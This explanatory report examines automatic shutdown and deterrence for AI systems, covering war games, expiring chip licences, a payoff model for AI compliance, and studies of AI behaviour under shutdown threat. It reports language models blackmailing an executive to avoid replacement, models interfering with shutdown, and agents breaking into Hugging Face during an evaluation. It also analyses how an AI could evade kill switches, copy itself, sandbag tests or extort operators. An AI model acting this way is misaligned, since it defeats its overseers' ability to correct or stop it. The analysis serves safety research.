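According to an article in War on the Rocks, war games are arguably more realistic than surveys because players make decisions, see how their opponents respond and have to deal with the result, while survey respondents only react to a few paragraphs. If researchers run a game only once or twice, part of its value lies in showing how the players reach their decisions.

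*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, draws on a war game about a conventional conflict. In the game's scenario, China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and they used this choice to signal resolve and commitment. Their behaviour is some of the best evidence that people see handing control to a machine as a way of making a threat.

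The machines' speed also caused unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Instead the fighting began to kill people, and she recalled that it "was a different game after that". The British public had feared something similar, which the MPs discounted. But a game's designers decide how its machines behave, so a single exploratory game can't show how often real machines would escalate.

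RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which seems to contradict the survey finding that removing a person makes a threat more credible. Both could be true, because an attacker can be convinced in either case that a response will follow. Killing a ship's crew gives their government a strong reason to respond, and an automatic launcher responds even without such a reason. Destroying a drone whose owner can accept its loss neither gives the owner a strong reason to respond nor triggers an automatic response.

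Backing down may also be harder when the opponent is a machine. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals in a crisis, especially attempts to de-escalate. If NATO recalled its aircraft in the Estonian scenario, Putin could recognise that it was backing down, while software might still count the aircraft as a violation.

Keeping a person in control does not guarantee better understanding. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game that was developed with help from Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution. In the game, an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and the United States and China both used many uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. People operated many of these remotely, which sharply limits what an operator can perceive even when the link is working.

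*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which an AI weapon fires automatically and misfires. It was designed mainly to compare their choices with those of language models. It examines how people handle an automated mistake but does not test whether they would have believed an automated threat.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* conflicts most clearly with the British surveys. It describes crisis games that the think tank ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The researchers varied the level of AI that a rival great power had adopted and found no observable effect on players' strategies, which still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools.

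One explanation is that a rival's general use of AI is much less frightening than a computer connected to a nuclear missile. Another is that automation stands out in a short survey text but is easier to overlook in a game, where players have much else to consider. If the second explanation is right, the surveys probably overstate the effect on real leaders, who would have even more to think about than the players.

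### Players who wanted a dead hand

Schneider has also run a nuclear crisis game in which players feared they were about to lose command of their own forces, which is closer to the problem Perimeter was built to solve. According to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article republished by Reader Supported News, some players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites, a broader form of the predelegation that Eisenhower approved. In many games, however, players wanted to automate the launch completely and let algorithms decide whether to retaliate. Schneider found this strategy the most unsettling.

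The fear of losing command was reasonable. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a series of war games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which some groups could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, many of these groups exploited the weakness, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of them launched a nuclear attack. Automation would not necessarily protect the other side, because a hacker might be able to disable the automatic system too, or set it off.

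These games show what a nuclear-armed government might want under pressure, while the British surveys measure how the target of a threat might react. A government could therefore be tempted to automate its arsenal even if doing so would barely change how its opponents react. The players in Schneider's game also had little time and rarely specified how their automatic systems would work. They could ask for a dead hand without choosing its sensors, trigger or off switch.

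## Automatic shutdown as a threat to AI systems, in proposals and models

Proposals for automatic AI shutdown are more technically detailed than the dead hands that players requested in war games. Some specify the circuits that would stop a chip. But very few treat shutdown as a threat that might change how an AI behaves. Most aim to stop unauthorised people from using advanced chips, to let governments halt AI development, or to limit the damage from an AI that has already escaped control.

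### Who has proposed automatic shutdown

*Dead switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the Soviet dead hand. It suggests putting a mechanical timer on the power supply to a cluster of AI chips. The timer would cut the power unless a human operator reset it within a set period, such as a week. The post also argues that a small threat of punishment makes people more likely to keep an agreement, but it applies this to AI companies rather than to the AI itself. The companies would have to halt work and undergo an audit after a serious incident.

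Another post, *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI*, proposes giving kill switches to company leaders, board members and politicians, any of whom could threaten to shut down a developer that ignored safety concerns. The United States and China could also hold switches for each other's leading laboratories, which the post compares to mutually assured destruction. People would operate most of these switches, but one type would trip automatically if a system used too much computing power.

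The most literal equivalent of a dead hand would be a mechanism that cut the power to AI systems if humanity died. An AI that needed the hardware would then have a reason to keep people alive. Online commenters have suggested this, but only in rough outline.

Companies have adopted partly automatic procedures. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), staff at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, receive an alert when an AI agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If they can't identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. A person still has to act, but the company has decided in advance what they must do if the evidence remains unclear. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic,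 a rival developer, is focusing more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown.

### Chips that stop when their licence expires

The most developed designs put the switch in the chips that train and run AI systems. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence lapsed, a security module would block the chip. The main purpose is to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

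Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a more elaborate version, which he calls a "deadman's switch". Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control a simple circuit that the chip needs, such as one that performs addition or routes data. The licence works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences, probably through the chip's owner.
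2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its circuit and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

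The allowance also starts at zero whenever somebody turns the chip on. The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a licence that covers one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. An AI that expected to lose its licence could therefore keep running longer by working slowly.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chips are doing and can enforce rules. The off switch has to work by expiry, shutting a chip down unless its permission to run is renewed, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop.

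| Proposal | Who signs | How often | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | The manufacturer or a regulator | Periodically | The chip |
| Petrie | For example, a national regulator or several countries together | Between twice a day and once a month in his examples | Circuits throughout the chip |
| Petrie and colleagues | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | A software update about every three months, plus licences of any length | The chip, or everything except a basic set of permitted uses |

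If the signers died or lost contact, the chips would use up their allowances and stop. Petrie treats this mainly as a danger to legitimate users. Because the public key is part of the circuit, destroying every copy of the secret key would permanently disable the chips. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and making licences last for days, to give engineers time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences to the site on a storage device. These precautions also weaken the dead man's switch, since anyone who obtained a backup key could keep an AI running after the official signers died.

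The number of signatures required involves a similar trade-off. Suppose five governments can sign, each has a 2 percent chance of failing to do so in a given period, and an AI has a 10 percent chance of tricking or coercing each one into signing. If all these events are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance of an accidental shutdown | Chance that the AI obtains enough signatures |
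|---|---|---|
| All five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| Any one | Practically zero | 41% |

Requiring three signatures looks like the best compromise, although a war or a cyberattack could silence several governments at once.

The signing would have to be automatic. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. Officials could not approve these individually, so a computer would keep signing until somebody told it to stop. If everyone entitled to stop it died, it might go on renewing licences indefinitely. To work as a dead man's switch, the scheme would need another timer that stopped the signing computer unless people regularly checked in.

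Related proposals include expiring licences in international agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing them now as part of a global "pause button", without waiting for the more sophisticated enclosures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes countries jointly building an off switch that could lead to a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) presents international governance as the technology's most distinctive use.

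All of this concerns what people and governments do with chips. Petrie and colleagues present automatic enforcement as a solution when deterrence fails, as with terrorists who don't fear punishment or states powerful enough to resist it.

### Signers who are alive but unwilling

An expiring licence stops the chips if the signers are dead, but living signers can always renew it. Suppose an AI has disobeyed its operators, and the government expects 60 units of harm from letting it continue. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same chips, stopping them might cause 80 units. The government would renew the licence, so, like the victim in the retaliation game, it could not deter an AI that predicted this.

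Expiry therefore protects against decapitation but not against the signers losing their nerve and renewing. To prevent that, they would need to give up the option to do so. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which owners commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel early. Other parties could verify these commitments, which were intended to help rival states or companies reassure each other but would also work as a commitment device against an AI.

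One possible rule would require regular tests of an AI during training and block further training if the AI exceeded a set level of ability. No official would have to decide whether to enforce the rule. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to design tests that still work if somebody has trained the AI to underperform on them.

### Options against an AI that has already escaped

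Licences have to be in place before a crisis. Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers three options the United States could use at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. People would have to order each of them during the crisis.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere and damage electronics with the resulting electromagnetic pulse. At its peak, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-protected targets. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to strongly affect an area the size of the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover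 a tenth of the world's land.

The attack would severely damage power and communications systems, which people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other countries might also mistake it for a nuclear first strike and retaliate. Over Russia, the explosions could cut leaders' communications and set off some of Perimeter's detectors, satisfying two of its conditions for retaliation.

Shutting down the internet would contain the AI without destroying it. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are based there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but the AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, private links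 and satellites. A shutdown would also disrupt financial systems, emergency services and much else.

The third option is to release other AI programs. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, while others would hunt it down and delete it. This might do less collateral damage, but it is speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too weak to win, but giving it enough freedom to do so might create a second rogue AI.

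Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning together for one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and methods to "deter, coerce, or persuade" an AI.

His options would also make poor threats. The first two would hurt people so badly that an AI might reasonably doubt any government would use them. A government could make the threat more credible by automating it, but a machine that set off 150 nuclear weapons when its software detected a rogue AI would be uncomfortably similar to Kahn's doomsday machine. Letting a licence expire does much less harm, so the threat is more believable.

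### States that threaten each other's AI projects

The best-known proposal for deterrence involving AI is directed at governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate the world through advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies or missile strikes on data centres.

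This differs from a dead hand because human leaders would gather intelligence, decide whether a rival had gone too far and order the attack. They would also act before the rival succeeded rather than afterwards. Most importantly, the threat is meant to change the rival government's behaviour, so it works the same way whether or not the AI knows about it or cares what happens to itself.

### When the prospect of shutdown deters an AI

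Suppose that an AI can either comply with its operators or defy them, for example by trying to take control of the computers it runs on. It gets *W* if it defies them successfully, *C* if it complies and 0 if the mechanism shuts it down. If *d* is its own estimate of its chance of defeating the mechanism, defiance is worth *d* × *W* on average. The AI is deterred when:

*d* < *C* / *W*

If *W* is 100 and *C* is 40, *d* must be below 40 percent, so the AI must expect the mechanism to work more than 60 percent of the time. A 5 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter the nuclear attacker in the earlier example, because it would have lost 19 times what it hoped to gain. Shutdown is a much milder punishment because the AI stands to gain 60 units by defying its operators and can lose only the 40 it would have had by complying.

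An AI with more modest aims is easier to deter. If *W* is 50 and *C* is 45, the AI can gain only 5 extra units by defying, so the mechanism needs to work only slightly more than 10 percent of the time.

False triggers weaken the threat. If the mechanism wrongly shuts down compliant systems 20 percent of the time, *C* falls from 45 to 36, and the mechanism must work more than 28 percent of the time.

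| Value of successful defiance | Value of compliance | False shutdowns | The mechanism must work more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | None | 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 20% | 68% |
| 50 | 45 | None | 10% |
| 50 | 45 | 20% | 28% |

The figures for false shutdowns apply only if an AI that successfully defies its operators also escapes the risk of a false shutdown, for example by disabling the switch. If the same 20 percent risk remained, *W* would fall from 50 to 40 and the requirement would stay at 10 percent. A faulty switch therefore gives an AI an extra reason to rebel only if rebelling gets rid of the switch.

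These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure *W* or *C* for a real system. An AI might not weigh its options this way.

### Deterring an AI and stopping it

A shutdown switch can stop an AI that doesn't know about it. It can also deter an AI that does, and this effect can be large near the level of reliability at which the AI stops trying. In the first example, if the switch works 59 percent of the time, the AI is still willing to try, and 41 percent of its attempts succeed. If the switch works 61 percent of the time and the AI knows this, it never tries. For an AI that doesn't care about being shut down, the same improvement only reduces the success rate from 41 to 39 percent.

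Engineers can test how often a switch cuts the power, but finding out whether the switch deters an AI is much harder. A developer would therefore be wise to build one that is reliable enough even if it has no deterrent effect.

Stopping an AI and deterring it also call for different policies on secrecy. Keeping a shutdown switch secret helps to stop an AI, because the AI can't prepare for a switch it doesn't know about, but a secret switch can't deter it.

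### Whether the threat meets the usual conditions

An automatic shutdown threat can deter an AI, like any adversary, only if the AI knows about the threat, believes that it works, cannot disable it, understands what triggers it and is safe if it complies. Developers can easily tell the AI about the threat, because they choose its training data and write its instructions. But they could just as easily describe a switch that does not exist, so the AI may have little reason to believe them.

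Testing would be more convincing. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* recommends testing kill switches regularly, as operators test the parts of a nuclear reactor. A data centre could let the licences on a few machines lapse and show that the machines stopped. This is an advantage over a nuclear dead hand, which governments cannot demonstrate in full. Petrie and colleagues want their designs to be fully open for inspection, which would also let a capable AI study them.

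Defining the trigger is harder. The security blocks in Petrie's design count operations and cannot detect whether an AI is obeying its operators. Somebody would have to identify disobedience and withhold the next licence, and they might blame the wrong system. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, one group of participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correctly identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need.

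An automatic limit on computing power gives a clearer trigger, but an AI could do great harm while staying just below it. A limit on ability may fail because, as Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by the time a system is dangerously capable, it may be too late to stop it from preventing its own shutdown. An AI that saw the limit approaching might also act early, as investors did under China's circuit breaker. It could comply only by remaining less capable or by appearing less capable than it was.

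Keeping a compliant AI safe from shutdown may be the hardest condition to meet. A false trigger could shut it down, and companies often replace their models, so an AI that always obeyed might still be switched off when its successor was ready. If the AI in the first example saw a 50 percent chance of being replaced this way, and thought escape would prevent it, *C* would fall from 40 to 20, and the mechanism would have to work more than 80 percent of the time. A promise to keep obedient systems running could strengthen deterrence, but it would be costly and the AI would have to believe it.

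### Whether an AI would mind being shut down

The model assumes that shutdown is bad for the AI. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of a common argument for this: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't pursue the goal once somebody has turned it off.

That reason is weaker if the AI can achieve much of its goal before the shutdown takes effect, or if another copy can carry on afterwards. Let *S* be what a defiant AI still gains when the mechanism works. It is deterred when:

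*d* < (*C* − *S*) / (*W* − *S*)

Suppose *W* is 100, *C* is 40, and *S*, the amount an AI can gain before its licence runs out, is 20. The mechanism must then work more than 75 percent of the time to deter the AI, instead of 60 percent. If *S* is 40 or more, even a perfect mechanism can't deter it. Short licences strengthen the threat by giving the AI less time, but they also make an accidental shutdown more likely if the connection fails.

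Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, deliberately made weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI break out. Just outside would be a button that shuts the AI down, and beyond that a much stronger sandbox. An AI too weak to reach the button would do useful work instead, while a dangerously capable one would escape the first sandbox and immediately press the button. The button could be a public website that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it, so the AI could trigger the shutdown by reaching the open web or persuading a person to visit the site.

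The proposal relies on strong assumptions, including that designers can anticipate every dangerous ability, that the AI will pursue the goal they gave it, and that people won't simply restart it in a stronger sandbox. Conitzer also worries that the AI might cause harm to make sure it stays off. If the method worked, deterrence would be impossible, because *S* would be larger than *C*. The operators could instead offer shutdown as a reward, and Conitzer suggests promising it to an AI that does a reasonable job.

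An AI might also accept shutdown because it trusts human judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that aims to help a person but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to the person. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 30 on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 30 − 50*e*, which is better than acting at once if *e* is below 40 percent.

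A robot already certain about the action would gain nothing by waiting. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argued in *Off-switching not guaranteed* that an AI might not value the chance to learn, or might not expect to learn what people really want.

The argument also depends on a person using the switch. The robot accepts being switched off because a person's decision to do so indicates that its plan was bad. A timer that runs out because the signers are dead does not indicate this. A robot that trusted its operators might therefore have a reason to respect their decisions but not an automatic shutdown, unless the trigger reliably indicated what they would have wanted.

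### Disabling the switch or running elsewhere

An AI that does mind being shut down has a reason to disable the switch first. Petrie's design makes this difficult by giving every chip thousands of independent blocks. An attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the circuits they control, and then repeat this on thousands of chips. The AI could instead steal the signers' keys or persuade the signers that it was safe.

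The mechanism can deter a moderately capable AI without being unbeatable. With *W* at 100 and *C* at 40, a 35 percent chance of defeating it is too low to be worth the risk. But a patient AI might comply until its chances improved. If it expected them to rise to 50 percent after another year of progress, the threat would only delay its defiance. *Dead switches as AI safety tools* accepts that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could realistically get round any switch that humans built. Its author wants to use the switches on earlier systems that might develop into a superintelligence.

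One commenter on the same post pointed out that a dead man's switch works only on hardware that has one, so people would also have to stop the AI from copying itself to other machines. The commenter thought that anyone who could guarantee that would probably have solved the wider problem of making AI safe. The post's author replied that an AI that lost 60 percent of its chips would immediately become less capable.

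Both points fit the model. A reduced copy worth 30 units to the AI would raise *S* to 30, and the mechanism would then have to work about 86 percent of the time. This assumes that the AI would value the copy's success as its own, which is not obvious.

CNAS notes that only a few countries make the most advanced chips, so they could agree to put the mechanism in all new ones. Chips already in use would still lack it, and Petrie expects new designs to take years to develop and longer to replace the old ones. Petrie and colleagues think their system could govern only the most advanced AI. It would offer less protection if dangerous systems came to need fewer or less advanced chips.

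### Extortion and dependence

An AI can also use an automatic switch to threaten people. If it helps to run a power grid, it could threaten to trigger its own shutdown unless the operators give it what it wants. An AI that values its continued operation would lose 40 units by carrying out this threat and gain nothing, so the operators have some reason to think it is bluffing. The threat is more credible if the AI doesn't mind being shut down or has a copy elsewhere, so an AI that is hard to deter may also be good at extortion. The threat is also more credible if the AI can cut off the signers and stop other systems while its own licence is still valid.

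People could abuse the switch too. A commenter on *Dead switches as AI safety tools* imagined a respected staff member threatening an AI with "virtual death" unless it served his private aims. If all five governments must sign to keep the AI running, any one of them can threaten to stop it, whereas if any three signatures are enough, three governments would have to withhold theirs together.

A more ordinary danger is that people come to rely on AI and then turn the safeguard off. Conitzer describes a system that works well for years until people are "extremely (possibly even existentially) dependent" on it, and then shuts itself down. He notes that even if people foresee this, they may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits instead of telling a suspect AI to stop. After a few false shutdowns, operators could remove the threat without openly abolishing the switch, by installing longer licences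 or renewing them without checking anything.

*Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a blog post, proposes that regulators require AI companies to keep weaker, safer models ready. If a dangerous model had to be shut down, its users would temporarily switch to one of these. The shutdown would then do less harm, so people would be more willing to go through with it and an AI would have less leverage to extort them. In the earlier example, if the backup models reduced the harm of stopping the chips from 80 units to 30, the government would let the licence expire.

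The chips could support such a fallback. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would let small groups of chips, and programs approved in advance as safe, run without a valid licence. But mistakes in these permanent permissions would be hard to correct, and an approved model might later turn out to be dangerous. The fallback would also leave more hardware running, which a rogue AI might try to use.

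### Making compliance worth more

Threats are only one way to influence *C* / *W*. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to make peaceful coexistence more valuable to both sides. They argue that under current law, humans and human-level AIs with conflicting goals would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, regardless of what the other did, even though both would be better off at peace.

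In an example with invented payoffs, each side gets 30 if neither attacks and 10 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side stays peaceful (50 instead of 30) or attacks (10 instead of 0), so both attack and get 10 each.

With an automatic shutdown that defeats an attack by the AI 60 percent of the time, attacking peaceful humans is worth only 20 to the AI on average, so it would prefer peace. But the shutdown threatens only the AI, and the humans still get 50 by attacking a peaceful AI. The AI can predict this. The dilemma remains because the AI still does better by fighting hostile humans, which is worth 4 on average instead of 0.

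Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the private-law rights that companies have, including the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect by itself. Contract and property rights would let humans and AIs both profit from trade, which would give humans a reason to keep a useful AI running and the AI a reason to cooperate.

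In the deterrence model, if these rights raised *C* from 40 to 70 while *W* stayed at 100, the mechanism would have to work only 30 percent of the time instead of 60. But an AI with property could use it to improve its chance of defeating the mechanism. It would still be deterred unless that chance rose to 70 percent, provided it trusted people to respect its rights. The right to claim damages might strengthen that trust, since an AI that was wrongly shut down and later restarted could seek compensation.

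## How AI systems have behaved when faced with shutdown or threats

The deterrence model assumes that an AI would rather keep running than be shut down, and that it weighs its chance of getting away with defiance. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions, mostly in invented scenarios. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provided evidence from OpenAI's agents acting on real computers.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

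In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately does harm to reach a goal or avoid replacement. In the main scenario, a language model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to pursue a business goal. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair, though nobody suggested that it blackmail him.

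*Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports that researchers closed off gentler options by telling the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. They counted a run as blackmail only if another language model judged it to be an attempt and a text search found threatening words sent to the right address. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

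When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the company's plans and the assistant's goal, the blackmail stopped. Restoring only the threat sometimes brought it back, which suggested an instinct for self-preservation. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that reading. If the post is right, the assistant protects itself because someone gave it a goal it cannot pursue once it is off, as in Russell's coffee example. Under either explanation, an AI has something to lose, but developers can rewrite an instruction much more easily than they can remove an instinct.

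In other tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### A threat that obedience could not avert

The executive intended to replace the assistant whatever it did, so *C*, the value of complying, was 0, and even a 1 percent chance of defeating the shutdown was worth taking.

The blackmail is roughly what the deterrence model predicts for an AI whose goal is to keep running, because the threat did not meet Schelling's condition that the pain must depend on the adversary's behaviour. The study shows that announcing an unavoidable shutdown can prompt harmful acts, but not whether the same assistant would have behaved well if doing so had kept it running.

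The same situation could easily arise outside a laboratory. Companies retire models on a schedule, and an AI with access to staff email might learn when it will be retired. An expiring licence would create a similar deadline if the AI learned that the signers were dead and that it could not get the licence renewed.

### Stated audits and named consequences

At least one experiment has tested deterrence more directly. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* reports that models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, misbehaved less when told how likely an audit was. Naming particular consequences, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the AI, made no consistent difference, although the models generally acknowledged them.

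A small extension of the deterrence model shows why the second result matters. Suppose that an AI expects replacement even if it behaves, that successful misconduct is worth *W* to it, and that an audit both defeats the misconduct and costs it a further *P*. If *q* is the chance of an audit, the AI holds back when:

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *P*)

If *W* and *P* are both 100, the audit must be more than 50 percent likely. If the AI also valued the engineers' jobs at 25, *P* would rise to 125 and the threshold would fall to about 44 percent. Naming the layoffs should then have reduced misconduct among models near the threshold. The paper concludes that self-preservation outweighed the named harm. But both of these consequences fell on others, so the result doesn't rule out that a harsher penalty for the AI itself would have an effect.

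The audits may not have worked through fear of a penalty either. In one condition, the researchers mentioned evaluation but gave no audit probabilities. Sonnet 4's misconduct fell as much as it did when an audit was very likely, so the model may have been responding to the idea of a test. R1 improved partly, and Opus 4 barely changed, which makes Opus 4's response to the audit probability better evidence of deterrence.

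These results support improving detection over devising harsher punishments. They leave the central case largely untested, because an audit is a different threat from an automatic shutdown that an AI can avoid by obeying. Stating a penalty might even backfire if it led a model that would have followed a plain rule to weigh the penalty against the gain from breaking it.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

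Other researchers have put language models on both sides of a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

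Threats seldom made the models back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts to strikes, after which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of these actions, and after 18 percent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, including a minimal one, and when models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

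GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In four open-ended games against other models, it signalled restraint and kept its word, but its opponents took advantage and it lost all four. In eight games with a set final turn, it escalated much further and won six. A player about to lose on the last turn is in a similar position to the email assistant awaiting replacement, because neither can gain by waiting.

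Payne argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but they played for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Because each pairing played only one game, the effect of credibility is hard to separate from each model's habits.

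The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended, and the opponent saw only the result. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen a lesser attack or warning, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. A malfunctioning dead hand might likewise start a war that its owners did not intend.

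The rules encouraged some of this aggression. The player who took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne's instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and dangerously tolerant of risk. A model that refused to concede may simply have been trying to win. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be highly confident, statistically, in every finding, and that newer models may behave differently.

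Earlier simulations had broadly similar results. According to Payne's summary, the language models in *Human vs. Machine* were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis. But the threats in all these games were against imaginary countries. The games show how language models reason about deterrence on behalf of a state, and provide little evidence about whether a model would obey to avoid its own shutdown.

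### What role-play can establish

A language model in an invented crisis may act as a character in such a story would. Anthropic found signs that a model's behaviour depends on whether it judges the crisis to be real. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider this question. It blackmailed in about 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. By contrast, the LessWrong post reports that telling models they might be under evaluation reduced harmful behaviour only slightly.

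These results make it hard to predict how often a model would cause harm in ordinary work from how often it does so in a staged scenario. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere, while a contrived scenario might produce harm that would almost never occur in ordinary work. Role-play can still show that a model is capable of an act and that certain pressures bring it out. An agent with a working email account can also do real damage even if it treats its job as fiction.

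### An attack traced nine days after it began

The July attack involved a real company. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says an internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents were trying to pass the test and had not been told to attack anyone outside it. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events.

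| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment | Traced it to an evaluation and decided that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Another alert led to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
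| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Had not yet detected the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led investigators to the connection | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | Investigators traced the remaining copies of the models | Stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and shut down one more related version on 29 July |

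Hugging Face had detected an attack but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Anyone who had promised to punish the attacker would have had to guess who it was or wait until a week after the attack ended. An automatic system might have identified the wrong party as the attacker, as Kahn's doomsday computer could.

OpenAI's responders gave too little weight to early alerts that were real, unlike the American officers who gave too much weight to a display of random numbers in the nuclear false alarm of June 1980. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

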